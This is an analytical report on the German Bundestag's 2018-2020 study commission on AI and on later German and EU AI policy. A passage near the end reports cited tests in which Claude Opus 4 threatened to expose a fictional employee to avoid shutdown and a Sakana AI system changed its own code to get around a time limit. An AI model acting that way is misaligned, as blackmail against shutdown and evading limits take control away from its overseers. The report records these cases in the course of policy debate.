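Upload filters check material before a platform publishes it. Debate about them had become heated because Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive obliges platforms to act against unlicensed uploads. The group regarded recognising copied material as largely solved, because software can identify a film clip even if someone has mirrored it or added noise. But it cannot reliably tell whether the clip is part of a parody or whether the uploader has a licence. Filters for hate speech are similarly unreliable at recognising irony and quotation. The group therefore strongly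 advised against routine use of AI upload filters without human control.

The English summary heads the recommendation "No upload filters for the time being", which is stricter than the text below it. The commission accepted filters that sort material for a human reviewer. It also accepted automatic deletion of content that nobody may distribute in any conceivable context. It wanted to prevent uncontrolled filtering "as far as possible" where the context matters or the law is not simple. Under this rule, a platform could let software flag a parody, but a person would have to decide whether to block it.

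The group's most contentious media proposal was a digital tax. Platforms use AI to recommend content and place advertisements, and the group believed this gave them a disproportionate share of the advertising market at the expense of media diversity. In September 2020 it recommended changes to competition law and, "if appropriate", a digital tax. The final report dropped "if appropriate" and described a tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media companies as a "useful instrument" alongside competition law. The tax would help publishers only if the state passed the revenue on to them or the platforms lost some of their advantage.

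Eight CDU/CSU members of parliament and four of the parliamentary group's experts dissented from the chapter on media markets that contains this proposal. They were very probably objecting to the tax, although the footnote in the English summary gives only their names. None of the three experts whom the CDU/CSU had sent to the media group signed the dissent. Two of them, Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, did sign the CDU/CSU dissent on data, so they were willing to dissent. They may have supported the tax, or at least not minded it enough to object.

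### Risk classes, liability and data law

The government's Data Ethics Commission had recommended in 2019 that lawmakers sort algorithmic systems into risk classes in advance. The study commission could not agree on this. One argument for advance classification is that developers would know their duties before they built a system, and authorities could intervene before it harmed anyone. The argument against it is that risk depends on how a system is used. The same recommendation software may be harmless in a shoe shop and dangerous in a pharmacy, so a general classification would either miss the danger or burden the shoe shop.

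The recommendations on page 64 of the final report are closer to the second view. The commission warned against treating all AI systems as suspect and wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications, with transparency duties that depend on how critical a system is in each case. But someone would still have to decide which applications are high-risk, so this is a coarser form of classification. The project groups went further in their own fields. The government group wanted to classify all state systems based on machine learning, and the media group wanted to grade recommendation systems by factors such as their reach, their degree of personalisation and whether children use them. The dispute seems to have been mainly about whether a single scheme should cover everyone, including private companies.

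The internet industry association eco (2020) sided with companies on the day the report was handed over. Its chair, Oliver Süme, urged lawmakers not to look only at risks or hinder new technology in advance with excessively strict rules, warning that Germany could otherwise lose out to competitors from Asia and the United States. The association's statement also cites a study it published with the consultancy Arthur D. Little, according to which widespread use of AI could raise Germany's gross domestic product by more than 13 per cent by 2025, a potential of about €488 billion. An argument against regulation would need to show how much of that sum a particular rule would cost, which the figure does not do. The commission's advice on page 64 was already close to eco's position.

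The commission preferred to leave supervision of AI to the authorities that already oversee each sector, which would add AI-specific requirements where a particular use created additional risks. An authority that approves medical devices already understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, while a new AI authority would have to learn this. The arrangement works less well for software used in many sectors. A hospital, a bank and a railway might all buy the same program to screen job applicants, but none of their regulators specialises in recruitment.

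The commission found existing liability law fundamentally suitable, provided that standards for AI ensured that people could trace what happens inside a system and prove it. Otherwise, a cyclist injured by a delivery robot may have a good legal claim and still lose because she cannot show what went wrong. The commission's view that there was "no urgent need" for new rules looks optimistic, because it left this problem to standards that did not yet exist. In public administration, by contrast, it treated the same problem, the opacity of learning systems, as a reason to exclude them from certain decisions.

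On data protection, the commission wanted to preserve the GDPR's balance between privacy and innovation. Industry codes of conduct and certification would clarify how the regulation applies to AI. The commission wanted these voluntary commitments evaluated after five years and replaced with statutory rules if necessary.

These proposals come from the chapter on law, whose recommendations the CDU/CSU rejected or qualified in its dissent on data. The party may have objected to the threat of statutory rules, to the inquiry into punishing people who re-identify anonymised data, or to the statement that the GDPR already struck the right balance. The last is the most likely explanation, because a majority in the business group, where the CDU/CSU held the most seats, had listed obstacles to processing personal data among Europe's disadvantages.

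## German policy since 2020 and the test of the report's expectations

### An hour in the chamber

Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, welcomed the report on the day of the handover as a "mammoth work" that would last as a reference. In the same statement, Bitkom (2020) rejected calls for a separate law on AI and wanted the availability of data to replace data minimisation as the guiding principle. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, had sat on the commission as an expert, so the association was not a fully independent judge. Bitkom (2019) had urged politicians to start acting on the interim results, such as the health proposals, without waiting for the full text. Neither statement mentions civil liberties. Bülchmann (2021), in *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie*, a two-page comment on the report in the journal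 Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management, asked whether AI is a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom.

The Bundestag set aside an hour on 5 November 2020 to debate the report. *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020) clarifies some points that the printed dissents leave open. Nadine Schön said that the CDU/CSU had used its dissent to argue for an "innovation-friendly" use of data. The party wanted to move from data minimisation to "data care", with data pools and trustees. Its objection to the chapters on data and law was therefore probably more about how much data anyone may collect than about particular penalties or codes of conduct. Schön also wanted regulation to depend on the context of use instead of finely graded risk classes.

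Mario Brandenburg said that the FDP had dissented rarely, for example to oppose regulating AI in advance. He compared Germany to a runner in last place who demands a speed limit for the others. Peter Felser said that the AfD had voted for the final report but considered it the lowest common denominator. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU said that the Left had abstained, and he blamed the Left and the AfD for most of the more than 90 pages of dissent. He counted both parties as "lost" to the consensus, although the AfD had voted for the report.

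The sharpest criticism concerned procedure. Petra Sitte of the Left accused the majority of putting off public involvement for at least a year and a half, until there were results to show. Anna Christmann of the Greens agreed that the online consultation had come far too late. Brandenburg would also have liked more participation, and he complained that two years of talk about high tech had produced "800 pages of low tech", meaning paper. Two weeks later, in the Bundestag's research committee, the SPD answered that the critics had never defined what they meant by "the public" or by participation. The point is fair, but it does not explain why the consultation platform opened only after half the project groups had published their results.

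At the same committee meeting, recorded in the Bundestag's *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021), the FDP objected that the report uses "risk" twice as often as "opportunity". This is a poor measure of tone, since every proposal for reducing a risk has to mention it. The Greens had a more substantial complaint. They had wanted a separate project group on research, but an informal "task force" had covered the subject instead, and it was unclear who worked on it. The Greens said this had made a detailed analysis of Germany's strengths and weaknesses in research impossible.

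The CDU/CSU said the commission had contributed to the public debate, and cited a Bitkom survey in which the share of people who saw AI as an opportunity rose from 48 per cent in 2018 to 62 per cent in 2020. The survey is not evidence that the commission contributed to the rise. Schön had conceded in the chamber that it would be presumptuous to give the commission all the credit.

### What the government took from it

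Convincing evidence of the commission's influence would be a measure that nobody had planned before the commission recommended it and whose drafters cited the commission as their reason. Such a measure is hard to find among the main ones since 2020. A ministry's mention of the commission shows only that officials knew of the report. A law that matches a recommendation is not strong evidence either, because the commission often recommended things that ministries or the EU were already preparing.

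The government had little time to consider the report. Members of parliament had pressed it on the interim results in April 2020, but in November it told the research committee that its 2018 AI strategy needed to be continued rather than revised. It published the update on 2 December, five weeks after the report was handed over. In a box on the commission, the German Federal Government (2020) wrote that it was including "relevant input" from the commission's work in all fields of action, but the box names no recommendation that the government adopted. The introduction describes the update as the product of seven expert forums that the government had held.

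The largest change in the update was an increase in planned spending on AI up to 2025, from €3 billion to €5 billion. The governing parties agreed on the increase in June 2020 as part of a stimulus package against the pandemic. Most of the commission's business group had called for considerably more money in 2019, so the commission may have helped build support for the increase, though the pandemic alone would explain the decision.

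The government was slow to spend the five billion euros it had announced. In May 2021 the Greens told the research committee that only €137 million had been paid out in 2020, and that at this rate the government would need 35 years to spend the full amount. The government replied that projects typically draw about a tenth of their total budget in the first year. By June 2024 the SPD claimed that spending had risen from €85 million in 2020 to more than €400 million in 2023, while the Greens, by then also in government, said that only half of the five billion had gone into the strategy. The two figures for 2020 presumably cover different budgets. On either figure, Germany was spending far less when the commission finished its work than one would expect from the five-billion total.

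The May 2021 meeting also dealt with an FDP motion, which the Bundestag's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021) summarises. Several of its eighteen demands closely follow the commission's wording. The FDP wanted lawmakers to wait for the EU's review of the GDPR before deciding on reforms to help firms comply, and it wanted regulatory sandboxes in places such as a particular hospital or a motorway. Both ideas, including the examples, come from the commission's business group, but the committee's summary of the motion does not credit the commission. Every other party voted against the motion, including parties whose members had helped to adopt the same ideas a year or two earlier. The SPD said the government was already meeting a number of the demands. The Greens criticised the lack of a European approach and were surprised that the FDP wanted extra regulation.

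At that meeting, the Greens made more modest use of the report, reminding the government that the commission had recommended doing more for women in AI education and asking what part this would play in its new university programme. The government had said that its strategy already reflected the commission's recommendations, so the question was a reasonable test. The government replied that 25 of the 45 professorships the research ministry had funded and filled had gone to women. It is doubtful that the commission had anything to do with this, as the plan for 100 AI professorships dates from 2018.

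By 2023 the commission's report was no longer much discussed. That year the CDU/CSU, now in opposition, moved that Germany build large AI models of its own. The committee report on that motion, the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024), does not mention the commission, although two of the seven members who signed it, Christmann and Sitte, had served on the commission.

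Some of the commission's members later took their experience into government. Brandenburg had joked in the debate that the FDP would take over a digital ministry at the end of 2021, and the party did get one, combined with transport. Daniela Kluckert, who had chaired the mobility group, became a parliamentary state secretary there, roughly a junior minister. Brandenburg took the same rank in the research ministry in 2022. Christmann became the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, and the government's coordinator for aerospace. The two years all three had spent on the subject may well have mattered more than any citation of the report, but this kind of influence is hard to trace in the documents.

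### Three German laws

The Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021 comes closest to the commission's advice. Works councils could already call in outside experts at the employer's expense, but they had to show that they needed one, and employers often disputed this. The act treats the need as established whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. If a company wants software to rank job applicants, for example, the council can insist on an expert, and only the choice of expert and the fee are left to negotiate. The act also covers AI that draws up a company's guidelines for selecting staff, and it allows a council to call in a mediator when it cannot agree with the employer on training.

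The work group had asked for much the same on experts and training, but also for a say in a learning system's goals, which the act does not grant. The commission's report may have influenced the draft, which the labour ministry, under an SPD minister, presented two months later. But the government had already promised in its 2018 strategy to secure co-determination over AI, so the ministry and the SPD members of the commission were probably drawing on the same plans.

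The law on autonomous driving, also from 2021, originated even more clearly outside the commission, because the governing parties had promised it in their 2018 coalition agreement, before the commission existed. It allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person supervises them and can switch them off remotely. The mobility group had been more interested in how such vehicles might help people in villages, and here later policy does resemble its vision. According to the Bundestag's *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland* (2026), the transport ministry has a programme of about €128 million for autonomous and connected driving in public transport. The research ministry is spending another €33 million on software that lets transport companies run driverless vehicles from different makers in one fleet.

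In the same answer, from June 2026, the government said it was not funding any test fields or real-world laboratories for autonomous driving. It had funded some before, so it may consider that phase over. The mobility group had also warned that hardly anyone knew how to verify a learning system. The government now requires that a vehicle be proven safe in every test case. But its cybersecurity agency was still preparing to commission a project on test criteria for complex systems in autonomous driving, almost six years after the commission had asked for such research.

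The Health Data Use Act of 2024 makes it easier for researchers to link data from different sources, and it lets a project that spans several federal states deal with one lead data protection authority. The commission had wanted both better access to health data and less legal fragmentation, but the act goes further than it proposed. The commission wanted patients to decide actively whether to release their data. Under the act, data from a patient's electronic record go to a national research centre unless the patient objects.

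In November 2020 the Left highlighted the commission's recommendation of a voluntary model, but lawmakers later chose a right to object because they wanted more complete data. The EU included a similar right in its regulation on a European Health Data Space, so Germany would have had difficulty keeping the commission's model in any case.

### The EU AI Act

The most important law on AI in Germany is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission outlined its approach in a white paper in February 2020, eight months before the study commission reported, and proposed the act in April 2021. Two weeks later, the German government told the research committee that regulating AI at national level alone would not be very clever. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

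The EU's AI Act settled the dispute over risk classes that the study commission could not resolve. The act bans a few practices and imposes strict duties on uses that it lists in advance as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Most other systems face few duties or none. The commission's majority had wanted to limit special requirements to high-risk applications, and the act largely does so. But the FDP had dissented against binding private companies to a list drawn up in advance, and Bitkom had opposed any separate AI law.

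Some provisions of the act resemble proposals in the report. Employers may not use AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which overlaps with the work group's wish to keep involuntary signals out of personnel software. Each member state must take part in at least one regulatory sandbox. Anyone who publishes a deep fake normally must label it. These similarities do not show that the act drew on the report, because many expert bodies were making similar proposals at the time, and the EU's own expert group had published its recommendations in 2019.

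Germany has been slow to adopt its implementing law, which names the supervisory authorities. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. In July 2025 the German ministries were still discussing the draft, as the government said in the Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Aufsicht* (2025). The digital ministry presented a draft that September which gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator of telecommunications and energy networks, and left existing authorities in charge of products such as medical devices. This arrangement is a compromise between the sector-by-sector supervision that the study commission preferred and a single AI authority. It would also fill the gap in the commission's model for software that employers in many sectors buy, such as applicant-screening programs.

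### Autonomous weapons: a ban on what?

The AI Act does not apply to military uses. In the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), an answer to the AfD dated 1 April, the German government said that it seeks an international "Verbot" (ban) of fully autonomous weapons, adopting the word over which the commission's government group had split. In the 2020 debate, Sitte had called "Ächtung" far too vague and said that Germany should demand an immediate ban.

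The ban would be narrow, however. The government distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants to ban only the last of these and to regulate the use of autonomous functions under human control. It also calls AI-supported weapons necessary for defence, and considers modern technology such as AI-supported loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, essential to NATO's deterrence. In 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow had wanted an answer on whether an officer who releases such a weapon for several hours remains in control. The defence ministry now has a 46-page concept on AI, but the government did not define human control in its answer, so the stronger wording might not prohibit any more weapons.

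The talks under the UN weapons convention have been slow. The AfD members who asked the questions said that states that lead in AI or have other strategic priorities were holding up decisions. They added that negotiators were working in 2026 on elements of a legal instrument for the convention's seventh review conference. The government declined to endorse their account as a whole, but the broad participation that the commission preferred brings this kind of delay.

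### Expectations against the record

The commission's low figures for AI use soon went out of date. Its work group had reported that 6 per cent of German firms used AI in 2020. The Federal Statistical Office, which surveys firms with at least ten employees, found 11 per cent in 2021, 12 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. The rise from 6 to 11 per cent probably reflects the change of survey more than faster adoption. The rise from 12 to 20 per cent is more informative, because it comes from a single series and followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

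The business group had blamed low uptake of AI on stalled pilot projects, poor infrastructure and Europe's dependence on foreign computing power. Adoption then rose quickly because American companies began to sell AI that any office could use through a web browser. Europe still depended on foreign computing power, so the rise counts against part of the group's explanation. It does not bring the group's vision of 2030 any closer, because the group envisaged German firms selling AI around the world, and the adoption figures include firms that buy AI as well as those that sell it.

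The decision to consider only weak AI has held up less well. The commission divided AI into systems for particular tasks and systems with the general abilities of a human, and the general-purpose models that followed fit neither category. A single model can draft a letter, translate it and write computer code. The EU AI Act defines such models partly by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently.

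AI systems have raised problems that the report does not cover without matching humans in everything. The commission's defenders could still argue that its forecast holds as worded, because no system yet has all the abilities of a human, but that would not justify the decision to leave everything beyond weak AI out of the report.

The study commission's error was common. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models either, and lawmakers added one during the negotiations. As late as November 2023, Germany, France and Italy wanted to regulate these models only through codes of conduct.

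The project group on media expected commentary to remain human work for the time being, but two years later ChatGPT could draft a commentary on almost anything. The project group on work was more careful, warning that AI might take over cognitive work and that automation might not turn out as well for workers as it had in the past. Software that drafts commentaries makes the first warning look well founded, but it does not show whether the second was right, because a newsroom that writes faster may employ fewer journalists or simply publish more.

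### Questions the commission did not ask

Members of the Bundestag have begun to ask about large AI models. In the 2024 committee report, the parties argued over who should provide the computing power to train them and whether Germany needs its own. The commission had discussed computing infrastructure, but mainly as something researchers and firms lacked for their separate applications.

In July 2025 the government answered thirty questions from the AfD about AI that resists control. The AfD cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional employee's private life to avoid being shut down, which it said happened in 84 per cent of runs. It also cited a research system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that had changed its own code to get around a time limit. The AfD asked whether the government would prohibit such changes, require approval for highly autonomous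 systems, or consider a moratorium on AI that can modify itself.

The government said it had no further information about the Claude test and pointed to the AI Act. Since August 2025, the act has required providers of general-purpose models to meet transparency and copyright duties. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, including risk management. The act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the government plans no national rules for them. Providers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk but do not need approval to release it.

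The study commission worried about learning systems whose decisions nobody could explain, and looked for remedies where the systems are used, such as a caseworker who can overrule the software or a works council with its own expert. Such remedies depend on the system complying when a person overrules it. The government reported project funding of about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 for research on safe and ethically responsible AI. It also gives five university AI centres a total of €50 million a year, and some of their work is on the same questions.
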